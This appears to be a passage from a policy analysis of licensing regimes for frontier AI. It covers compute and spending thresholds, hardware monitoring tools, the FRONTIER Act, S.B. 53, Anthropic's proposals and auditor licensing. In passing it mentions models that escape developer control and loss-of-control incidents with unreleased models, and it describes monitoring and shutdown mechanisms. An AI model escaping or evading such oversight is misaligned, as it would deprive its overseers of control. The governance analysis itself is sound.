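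Graphics hardware could be covered too, because the draft's definition of AI chips may include hardware that can be effectively repurposed for AI. Forty-eight RTX 4090s have a combined TPP of about 253,700, slightly more than 16 H100s. An animation studio or gaming venue with 48 of these cards in one building could therefore have to register them. The drafters are right that nobody would cross the threshold by accident with a few old games consoles, but a business with this many graphics cards could.

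The lower the threshold, the more common such cases are. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, enough power for about 100 H100s. Only some of them contain AI chips. A licensing agency could plausibly inspect every large AI data centre in its country, but with a 0.1-megawatt threshold it would spend much of its time ruling out data centres used by hospitals, banks and web hosts.

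Inference services are the hardest case. A company that answers questions for millions of users may run 100,000 chips without training anything. If the law is meant to control training, a cluster threshold covers this company unnecessarily. However, the Bureau of Industry and Security considers that running advanced models can also support weapons development and cyber-espionage, and its November rule covers both training and inference.

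That rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products in online shops or posts on social media. The exemption is reasonable, but it brings back the problem of defining software. If a shop uses a large language model to recommend products, officials must decide whether the system counts as a recommender. This question affects far fewer people than a legal definition of AI would, because it arises only for operators with hundreds of advanced chips.

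### Monitoring tools that work today

Ansari assesses 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware and finds that those closest to being usable are mostly administrative. Several appear at more than one level of readiness because only their simpler versions are ready.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, rough monitoring of electricity use, physical inspections, export controls, licences based on reported compute |
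| Needs engineering | Identity checks on cloud customers, chip registries, software that confirms a chip's location |
| Needs research and development | Tamper-resistant operation counters on chips, cryptographic proof of what a developer trained, off-switches built into chips |
| Speculative | Chips that start a large run only after several governments sign electronically, limits on networking built into chips |

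Software location checks are among the more promising tools. A trusted server sends a coded question to a chip and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The Chip Security Act's location requirement is therefore more realistic than a requirement that chips report how much training they have done.

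Electricity records can reveal a large cluster, but they alone cannot show whether it is being used for AI training, climate simulation or financial modelling. Programs that combine power use with other signals have identified AI training with 95% accuracy when operators cooperated. Even at that accuracy, there would be many false alarms if few jobs were AI training. If 20 of a data centre's 1,000 jobs were AI training, and the program were right 95% of the time about both kinds of job, it would correctly flag 19 jobs and wrongly flag 49.

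An H100 already has counters that record its operations, but NVIDIA built them for debugging, not to give inspectors proof. Researchers have also proposed chips that need a renewable digital licence and drop to 1% of their normal performance when it expires, though no such chips exist yet. These chips would enforce the legal licence in hardware. They would also give whoever issues the licences power over other countries' computing, and Ansari expects many governments to reject that.

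A national agency could manage without controls built into the chips, because it can inspect buildings, demand records and punish false declarations. A treaty between rivals would depend much more on such controls. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them, followed by another four years before enough chips have them. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling by a factor of three each year, it would be about 400 to 6,600 times lower by then, and inspectors would have to find correspondingly smaller clusters.

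## Adding company size to the threshold and updating it

A licensing law can also consider the size of the company training the model, measured by revenue or spending. Accountants already track both, so an agency can check them before a training run begins. Several recent American proposals combine company size with a compute threshold, so that a small company training a large model has fewer duties than a large company would, or none.

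### The case for regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) go further in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. They argue for entity-based regulation, in which rules for the most advanced AI apply to a company because of what it spends or does, not because of any feature of its models.

They argue, in part, that compute thresholds already miss capable models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and programming. Its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations.

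They argue, more distinctively, that some dangers do not come from any single model. A developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might own a very capable agent that lacks knowledge of dangerous biology and a weaker model that has it, which could be riskier together than either is alone. Hundreds of small models working together could also be as dangerous as one large model, even though none of them crosses a compute threshold.

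Ball and Ramakrishnan compare banks with drug companies. A drug company rarely does anything that makes a pill more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so US law regulates drugs product by product. A failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe financial product risky, so many banking rules depend on the bank's size and other characteristics. AI developers resemble banks in this respect because they keep changing their models after release.

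Regulating the company also makes it less important to decide when a changed model becomes a new one, which is difficult. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill of July 2026, would require a developer to publish a report when it deploys a model that is new or has a "substantial modification", but it leaves the criteria for a substantial modification to officials, who would have 180 days to write them. A company-level rule could instead require a disclosure every few months covering everything the company is training or running.

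Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording that would cover a company if it spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. The research must aim at models that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, with reasoning or adaptability comparable to a typical person's. That comparison is as vague as those in older definitions of AI, but the spending test makes the vagueness less harmful. A student whose training run costs $20 would not be covered under any definition of "reasoning".

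### Doubts about developer-level thresholds

In its final report of June 2025, however, the expert group that advised California's governor on frontier AI considered generic developer-level thresholds undesirable for the AI industry as it stood. Size can be a poor guide to what a company builds. A supermarket chain with 200,000 employees may train nothing larger than a sales forecast, while a laboratory with 100 employees may train one of the largest models in the world. This objection is strongest against thresholds based on headcount or total revenue, and weaker against Ball and Ramakrishnan's test, which excludes the supermarket's other business and would cover the laboratory if it spent enough.

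A developer could evade a spending test by dividing its research among several companies so that each spends less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry where only five to ten American firms work at the frontier.

A spending threshold may miss dangerous abilities that spread to developers far below it. A training run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in chip rental in 2024, so a company could do several a year and stay under the $1 billion line. The cost of matching a given model also falls every year. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer for risks from models behind the frontier, but they think special rules for the largest developers would still be necessary.

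They also accept that a law could combine the two approaches, for instance by covering any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and spends more than a set amount. Ball has separately drafted a statute with a popularity test, which a developer meets if it and its affiliates average at least 25 million monthly users in the United States over a year. A laboratory that has not yet released a product would not meet that test, however much it spent.

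### The three tiers of the FRONTIER Act

Under the FRONTIER Act, compute determines who is covered and company size determines how much they must do. The US House text has three tiers.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report on each new model, and incident reports within 72 hours |
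| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | The same, plus a published safety framework, a yearly compliance audit and registration |
| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | The same, plus continuing assessment by a licensed auditor |

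The lowest tier in the July bill has no financial test. The June discussion draft included a revenue threshold for frontier developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That threshold would have helped a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell, but under the July bill such a laboratory has at least the basic duties.

The bill defines AI spending broadly, to include development, training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, regardless of how the company accounts for the money. If a developer buys $1.5 billion of chips for training, the whole price counts at once, even if its accounts spread the cost over five years. But the definition gives no method for dividing the price when the same chips are also used to answer customers' questions.

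The bill counts affiliates' revenue and spending toward the threshold, which should prevent a developer from avoiding it by splitting itself up. But the bill defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that leaves out a parent company that owns its subsidiary directly. This is probably a drafting mistake, and Congress could fix it by adding "directly or" before that phrase.

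A developer must pass both the spending test and the revenue test to move up a tier. A company with $9 billion of AI spending and $49 million of revenue over three years would stay in the lowest tier, with no duty to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor. That is hard to justify for a law about catastrophic risk, since a model can be stolen or escape its developer's control before it earns anything. Dropping the revenue test from the middle tier would close the gap. It would burden some companies that have no income, but a company that has spent $1 billion can afford an audit.

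### California's test and Anthropic's

California's S.B. 53 places some duties on every frontier developer. Developers whose gross revenue, including affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year have additional duties, such as publishing a safety framework. That revenue threshold is about 30 times the FRONTIER Act's middle one, which works out to less than $17 million a year.

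When Anthropic endorsed S.B. 53, it listed the compute threshold among the parts that lawmakers should build on. Anthropic (2026) then proposed a lower one in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June. A developer would be covered if it met both of these conditions:

- it develops models that take more than 10^25 operations to train;
- it earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

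Because of the "or", a company with no revenue can be covered through its spending. Unlike the FRONTIER Act and S.B. 53, the proposal has no lower tier, so a developer that does not meet the financial test has no duties under it.

Three hypothetical developers show how the rules differ. A university group has trained a model with 2 × 10^25 operations for perhaps $14 million. A start-up with no revenue spent $2 billion on AI research in the past year and has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. A large company earns $30 billion a year from AI, spends $20 billion a year developing it, and has trained a model with 10^27 operations.

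| Rule | University group | Start-up | Large company |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Not covered | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
| California, S.B. 53 | Not covered | Lower tier | Upper tier |
| Anthropic's framework | Not covered, because it fails the financial test | Covered, because of its spending | Covered |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Presumed to pose systemic risk if it puts the model on the market | The same | The same |

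Every rule covers the large company, so the rules differ mainly in how they treat the university group and the start-up. The EU's threshold has no financial test and puts the university group in the same class as a company that spends more than a thousand times as much. None of the American rules cover the group. The two rules with a compute threshold of 10^26 impose only basic duties on the start-up, while Anthropic's framework would impose the full set.

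Whether the start-up is covered also depends on the accounting period. If it had spread its $2 billion evenly over three years, it would have spent about $670 million a year and fallen outside both Anthropic's framework and Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording. The FRONTIER Act would still count the full amount, because it adds up spending over 36 months. If the start-up then earned $51 million from its first product, it would become a large frontier developer on the first day of the next month, and would normally have 90 days to publish a safety framework. California would not classify it as one until the year after it first earned more than $500 million in a year.

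The type of revenue counted also matters. A private university with a teaching hospital can easily take in more than $500 million a year. If it ever trained a model above 10^26 operations, California might treat it as a large frontier developer even though none of that money came from AI. Anthropic's framework avoids this by counting only revenue derived from AI, but someone must then decide how much of a software subscription pays for the AI features.

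### Would a line at 10^25 catch start-ups?

In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). In a post titled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?", David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

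The answer to the question in his title is no. On 30 November Sacks repeated the objection, and EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported that the leading models used about 10^27 operations, 100 times the proposed line. A training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024 and probably costs around $4 million now, because chips have improved. Many start-ups can raise that much, and more will be able to as prices fall, so Sacks would be right if compute were the only test.

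But Anthropic's proposal also has a financial test. In a post quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, described the leaked draft as a translation of the June framework's ideas into legislative language. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* likewise limits the rules to companies above the $500 million or $1 billion line. A start-up that spends $50 million a year and earns $20 million would be exempt even if it trained ten models above 10^25 operations. Cheaper training would not change that, because although it would bring more companies above the compute threshold, it would also let them train such models while spending far less than $1 billion. Sacks's prediction therefore requires either a bill without the financial test or a Silicon Valley where most companies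 earn hundreds of millions of dollars from AI.

A few start-ups would still be covered. Cesar Fernandez, who leads Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED replied that a handful arguably could, since a competitive frontier model now takes billions of dollars to develop. The hypothetical start-up with $2 billion of spending, whose model is 30 times above the threshold, is one of these. It is not the kind of small firm people usually worry about regulating.

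The proposal could cover more established software companies because its scope provisions contain no rule for fine-tuning. Suppose a company earns $600 million a year from accounting software with AI features, and fine-tunes a free model that someone else trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. If the law added the original training to the company's own, as California's definition of a frontier model does, the company could be covered after spending a few thousand dollars on computation. An exemption for small modifications, like the EU's one-third test, would prevent this.

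Sacks also argues that safety rules have fixed costs, which rich companies can absorb more easily than small ones. This is true of most regulation and is a good reason for a financial test. If complying cost $5 million a year, a developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 1% of it, while one with $10 million would spend half. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that, in an earlier dispute with Sacks, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that put frontier companies at a disadvantage. The company has an obvious interest in how people see its proposals, but this one would regulate Anthropic and exempt its smaller rivals.

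### Raising and lowering the threshold

No number in these rules will stay appropriate for long. Whether lawmakers should raise or lower a compute threshold depends on what the law aims to cover. A threshold meant to cover only the most advanced models should rise as the largest training runs grow, while one meant to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability should fall as better algorithms let developers reach that ability with less compute.

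A threshold meant to keep pace with the frontier soon differs greatly from one meant to track a given ability. If training compute kept growing four- to fivefold a year, a frontier threshold of 10^26 operations would have to rise to around 2 × 10^27 within two years. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, an ability threshold would have to drop from 10^26 to about 10^25 in the same period. A law that does not state its aim leaves officials to choose between two numbers almost 200 times apart.

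Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would review the compute and financial thresholds at least every two years, and could raise them by regulation but not lower them. Yet the bill also requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold at the level that best separates developers who present catastrophic risk from those who do not, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. If the Under Secretary found that models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations had become dangerous, he or she could publish the finding, but only Congress could lower the compute threshold.

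There is a reasonable case for this limit. It assures start-ups that an agency cannot gradually extend the rules to them, and it leaves any expansion of the law to elected politicians. It also prevents a future administration from lowering the threshold to harass small developers it dislikes. But the limit suits a law meant to track the most advanced models better than one meant to prevent catastrophes. The limit matters less for the financial thresholds, because inflation slowly lowers their real value and officials mainly need the power to raise them.

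The other rules are more flexible on paper.

| Rule | Who moves the threshold | Direction | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce | Up only | Review at least every two years |
| California, S.B. 53 | The legislature, on a state department's advice | Either | Yearly recommendations from 2027 |
| Anthropic's framework | Not settled, but an agency reviews the criteria | Either | Review at least once a year |
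| EU AI Act | European Commission | Either | When the state of the art requires it |

To change the threshold, the Commission would use a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member governments objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. This is much faster than amending the AI Act. The Act names algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change, but the threshold has stayed at 10^25.

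Anthropic suggests in its framework that a threshold based on capabilities may become necessary as dangerous models take less compute to train. Its leaked bill appears less adaptable. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the bill "remarkably rigid" because the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The bill would also override many state laws, so stronger rules would have to come from Congress.

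A legislature could avoid repeated decisions by writing an adjustment into the law. Anthropic's framework does this for its $500 million revenue threshold, which would rise with inflation. That works because the government publishes a monthly price index, but nobody publishes an accepted index of algorithmic efficiency. An automatic formula for compute could therefore soon be badly wrong. A fixed schedule, such as halving the compute threshold every year unless the agency decides otherwise, would at least be predictable.

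A law could instead set the threshold relative to the largest training run to date, covering every run that uses at least a tenth as much compute. The largest run so far used about 10^27 operations, so the threshold would now be 10^26, the same as in the American state laws. It would rise as the largest run grew, without any decision by officials. Erben and colleagues similarly aim to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models, but this fixes the number of models instead of the ratio.

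A relative threshold would suit a law meant to find new dangers early, but it would be poor at containing known ones. The hypothetical start-up's run of 3 × 10^26 operations would be covered today, but a similar run a year from now would probably fall below the threshold, even though the resulting model would be at least as capable. Developers would also have trouble applying the rule, because companies often keep their training compute secret. If a rival secretly finished a run of 10^28 operations, the threshold would jump to 10^27 and nobody else would know. The agency could solve this by collecting the figures in confidence and publishing one number each year.

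Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act defines a frontier model by its capabilities rather than by a fixed compute threshold, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. Its definition also covers systems that combine several models, which answers one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's objections. Such a definition does not need updating as algorithms improve, but the tests used to measure capabilities do.

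However the threshold is updated, a licensing law needs a rule for projects already under way when it changes. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new threshold would take effect at least 180 days after publication and would apply only to later obligations. For a licence to train, the simplest rule is that the threshold in force on the day a run starts governs that run. A developer that lawfully began a 90-day run could then finish it, and one planning its next run would have about six months' notice that it needed to apply for a licence.

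## What should need permission: training, release or auditing

A threshold decides which companies a law covers, but the law must also say what they need permission to do. It could require an agency's approval before a company buys chips, starts a training run, uses the finished model in its own work, or releases it. The law could instead license only the auditors who check the company. An agency that decides later has better evidence, but its refusal can prevent less harm.

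### What an agency can know at each stage

When a company applies to buy chips, the agency can find out who owns it, how many chips it wants and where they will go, but this doesn't reveal what the company will train. A wrong refusal may leave a weather service without a computer it needs, while a wrong approval gives the buyer hardware that will work for years and can carry out many runs. LawAI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) describes a comprehensive oversight regime that starts with the government tracking and licensing hardware.

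Before a training run, the developer can show the agency its planned compute, data, training code and protections against theft, but the agency can only forecast the model's abilities. If it wrongly refuses permission, it stops a harmless project, and the mistake may never come to light because nobody can test a model that does not exist. A wrong approval lets the developer create dangerous weights that a thief could copy, although the agency can still block the model's release if the law requires permission for that too.

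Once training ends, testers can examine the model, and the developer can use it internally to write code or run experiments. Most proposals used to ignore this internal use. In September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate to require more examination of models before internal deployment as well as before release, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The groups complained that companies had not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. An agency that wrongly approved internal use would give an unreliable model access to the company's systems, while a wrongful refusal would deprive the developer of a tool it may want for safety research. A permit requirement for internal use would also need an exemption for testing, since testers must run a model to evaluate it.

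At release, the agency can have full test results and access to the model. A wrong refusal wastes the money the developer has already spent on training and denies customers a useful product. The harm from a wrong approval depends on how the developer releases the model. The agency can later order a developer that keeps the weights and sells access online to withdraw the service, but it cannot recall copies of published weights.

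The agency licenses an auditor by judging the firm's staff, methods and independence. It can do this before any particular model exists, and can later compare the firm's reports with what happened. It might wrongly refuse a firm, which removes it from a small market, or wrongly approve one, which casts doubt on every model the firm assesses. Ordinary programmers need no permission under this approach, however broadly the law defines AI.

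### Two full drafts from 2024

The early licensing proposals left most of these choices open. In his 2023 Senate testimony, Altman suggested an agency that would license AI efforts above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke those licences. He did not say how the agency would measure capabilities before training. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework of the same year made its licence conditional on risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reports of harmful incidents, but it was an outline without detailed legal definitions.

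The Center for AI Policy wrote a full bill in April 2024 and offered it to Congress as a model. Its announcement, *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), argues that private AI companies lack the right incentives to deal with the risk. Mowshowitz goes through the bill clause by clause in *RTFB*, a commentary on his blog.

The bill sorted AI systems into four tiers. A system whose final training run took less than 10^24 operations started in the lowest tier, where the developer had no duties. At 10^24 or more, the developer had to register a training plan that named the people responsible, the maximum compute, the purpose and the location. The plan also had to include the system's final benchmark scores, which Mowshowitz found odd to require before training. The developer then had to test the system every month. If it reached 80% on any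 of certain benchmarks, the developer had to report this and stop training, because the system had moved up to the "high-concern" tier.

High-concern systems would need four permits. A hardware permit would cover one collection of chips, and a training permit would cover one system with the features described in the application. A third permit would cover possession of one set of weights, and a fourth would cover the release of one model version to one set of users. A substantial change would require a new application. Three randomly chosen officials would review each application within 60 days.

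Suppose a developer plans a 90-day training run, and its model scores above 80% on a benchmark at the second monthly test. The developer must then stop training and apply for a license. If the panel takes the full 60 days and the chips stand idle, the company pays for 150 days of computing to get 90 days of training. A run that only needs to be registered under the 10^24 threshold when it starts can therefore need a license before it ends.

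Someone who trained a system after the agency had refused a permit could face 10 to 25 years in prison, while someone who used or improved a frontier model without ever applying faced six months to a year. Mowshowitz objected that a developer who expected a refusal would be safer not applying.

In December 2024 five senators, led by Mitt Romney, introduced a narrower bill, S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024). It dealt only with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if they were general-purpose or designed for outputs related to biology, chemistry, nuclear technology or cyber capabilities. Including specialised models closed a gap that the words "generality of output" leave in later bills, although few biological models come anywhere near 10^26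 operations.

| Stage | Center for AI Policy's bill | S. 5616 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Permit for a specific collection of hardware | Owners report data centres that can perform 10^20 operations per second, and chip sellers and cloud companies check foreign customers |
| Training run | Registration and monthly tests from 10^24 operations, and a permit for high-concern systems | Safety and security standards, with reports, but no permit |
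| Holding the weights | Permit for each set of weights | Security standards |
| Release | Permit for one version and one set of users | Evaluation and notice, with a possible review and ban |

The strongest power in S. 5616 applied at release. A developer had to evaluate its model with a test designed by a new office in the Commerce Department, then send in the results with a notice. The Under Secretary in charge could start a review and had 90 days from accepting the notice to finish it. The Under Secretary could prohibit release if the developer had not sufficiently reduced the risks. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model faced up to ten years in prison.

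The text does not clearly require a developer to wait for the review before releasing a model. It bans release only if the Under Secretary "has" already prohibited it, and it leaves timelines to later regulations. On a literal reading, a company could send its notice on Monday and release the model on Tuesday. The Under Secretary could still cut off further access to an online service, but a ban would be almost useless once the weights were published. Regulations that imposed a 90-day wait would mostly fix this. The rule would then be close to a licence, although a developer could proceed if the office did not respond.

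The bill covered only models "accessible to users in the United States". This made it unclear whether the duties during training applied, because an unreleased model is accessible to users only if the developer's own staff count as users. The bill also defined deployment as giving access to people outside the developer's custody, so a company could use a dangerous model internally without any review.

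The bill's baseline for measuring risk would also have shifted over time. Evaluators would have had to compare what a person could do with a covered model to what they could do without one. If a smaller model, trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, already helped people plan a cyberattack, that help would count towards the baseline. As small models improved, a large model could pass the test even if an earlier model with the same abilities had failed. This makes sense if the law is meant to measure only the risk a release adds, but it doesn't address the risk from the small models.

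AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists S. 5616 as defunct. Hawley and Blumenthal returned in 2025 with S. 2938, which also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a developer could not deploy a covered system without joining a federal testing programme and handing over whatever the programme requested, including code, training data and weights. The fine would be at least $1 million a day. Deployment depends on cooperating with the tests, and an honest developer can predict that more easily than a passing grade. The bill leaves full licensing for later. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* notes that Congress would receive a detailed oversight plan within 360 days, which could recommend licensing.

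### Licensed auditors in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 requires a licence only from auditors, which it calls independent verification organisations. Each developer in its highest tier would have to hire one for continuing assessment. The US House of Representatives text requires an applicant to show that it is independent of the AI industry and to submit a plan describing its tests, methods and staff qualifications. The Under Secretary must find every element of the plan adequate before granting a licence.

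An auditor can lose its licence for a misleading plan, obsolete methods or a loss of independence. It can also lose its licence if models it has verified turn out to lack acceptable protection, unless it had identified the failure and recommended an adequate remedy, and the developer had not acted. This rule gives auditors a strong reason to record the problems they find. It may also encourage them to recommend every conceivable precaution, so that any later failure is the developer's fault.

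Auditors would have a difficult standard to apply. Protection is "acceptable" if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Suppose an auditor expects a model to bring $5 billion in benefits and thinks it could cause one incident costing $100 billion. The model passes if the chance of the incident is 1%, because the expected harm is $1 billion, but fails if the chance is 10%, because the expected harm is $10 billion. Nobody has a reliable way to tell those two probabilities apart for an event that has never happened.

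A developer does not need the auditor's approval to release a model, but an auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Office of Representative Trahan says the Secretary could then suspend or restrict development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only on a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington.

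These limits address many of the complaints about open-ended discretion, but they leave a gap when an auditor finds a model's safeguards inadequate without finding that a catastrophe is imminent. The July bill lets later regulations specify when a developer must correct such faults, but its emergency power would not apply. Trahan's November revisions add corrective orders, which suit this case because an official can require a repair without shutting the model down.

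Licensing auditors also raises the question of who can do the work. Supporters and sceptics agree that the science is immature, but draw different conclusions. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for private auditors because adequate tests do not exist yet. It says a licensed market would bring money and talent to a field that now depends on a few small groups such as METR and Apollo Research. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government must do the checking at first, because an independent private market will take time to develop. Starting with the government seems safer for a law whose duties take effect immediately. A new auditor with one very large client would find it hard to give that client bad news, even if its licence depended on independence.

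### Powers to block a model in late 2026

Hashim reports that Anthropic's leaked draft would let evaluators certify themselves, without a licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicts that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not require it to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

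A court would protect developers from a vindictive official better than an agency could, but it would act more slowly and know less about AI. The FRONTIER Act works better in an emergency because an official can act first and must justify the order soon afterward. Anthropic's draft would suit a permanent ban, where a few more weeks matter less and the developer has more to lose.

By then, developers had reason to fear official discretion. The June executive order disclaims mandatory licensing, and the contractor Tyto Athene describes the scheme it set up as one in which developers can voluntarily give the government access to models up to 30 days before release. But ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De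 Facto Licensing System* (2026) recounts that OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

Anthropic was legally required to comply, while OpenAI only agreed to a request. But a company that has just seen a rival's products disappear may not feel free to refuse. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, accepts that an administration may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. It wants Congress to require public disclosure and access to the courts, because a secret process would let a president delay one company's model and approve a competitor's.

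The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would give developers some protection against informal pressure, but officials might still be able to use export controls again by giving a different reason, such as keeping a model from a foreign rival.

Other proposals would put the power elsewhere. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would require the most advanced developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). In September, senators discussed letting the Commerce Secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US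 Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders went furthest, with a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

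The newest proposal is the SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined on 19 November. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and a "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It would let states adopt stronger rules, whereas the FRONTIER Act would override state laws on the same subjects. The sponsors are still taking advice on the bill's text. Most of these proposals would let a company train and release a model without permission, but allow officials to intervene if they see a problem.

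### What aviation can and cannot teach

Aviation law widens permission in steps. In the United States, a manufacturer can fly a prototype under an experimental certificate, which restricts where the aircraft flies and who is on board. The design needs a type certificate before the manufacturer can sell the aircraft for passenger service, and each aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate. An AI law could similarly allow tests in a secure facility, then wider internal use, then release.

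Aviation also illustrates the risk of private checking. The Federal Aviation Administration lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, Congress tightened the arrangement in 2020. The FRONTIER Act's attention to independence from the developer is therefore justified.

The comparison with aircraft fails in two ways. Engineers know what forces a wing must withstand and can test one until it breaks, but nobody can list everything that a general-purpose model might do. Airlines also knew where every 737 MAX was when regulators grounded it, whereas thousands of people can copy a model's published weights before anyone discovers a fault. A permit for publishing weights may therefore need to be stricter than one for an online service, even when both use the same model.

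### Objections to licensing developers

The most common complaint about licences, which Guha and colleagues share, is that they protect established companies. Mowshowitz supports permits for dangerous models, but he objected that the Center for AI Policy's bill would have officials score applicants partly on their resources and reputation. A newcomer could therefore meet every technical requirement and still be refused a permit. He also worried that officials could use this discretion against a company they disliked.

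Supporters have partial answers. The Center's bill would have waived fees for research and open-source projects and offered a form of less than two pages for systems such as weather forecasting and fraud detection. Jason Green-Lowe, the Center's director, defended its rules as narrowly targeted. These measures would make applying easier but would not limit the regulator's discretion. Objective conditions, such as a required level of security, would do more to limit it if anyone who met them had a right to the permit.

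Open models are a harder case. The Center's bill would have judged a release partly on whether the developer could trace the model's use, prevent dangerous changes and shut it down. A developer that publishes weights can do none of these things. Mowshowitz counted five of the bill's eight considerations that an open model would fail. The bill told officials not to reject open models automatically and to weigh the benefits of collaborative development, but he could not see how a high-concern open model would ever pass.

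Mowshowitz regards this outcome as correct and expects no compromise to satisfy Marc Andreessen, Richard Sutton, Yann LeCun and other defenders of open models. The disagreement is mainly about whether such models are dangerous, so a better application form will not settle it. But a licensing law can limit the damage to open development by requiring a permit only for models that have shown a specific dangerous ability. Even for those models, Mowshowitz thinks a developer might be able to share the source code or training data.

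Critics also doubt that officials know enough to decide which models to license. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. This objection also applies to licensing auditors, but it is stronger against licensing models, because an agency without good tests must either refuse harmless models or approve models it does not understand.

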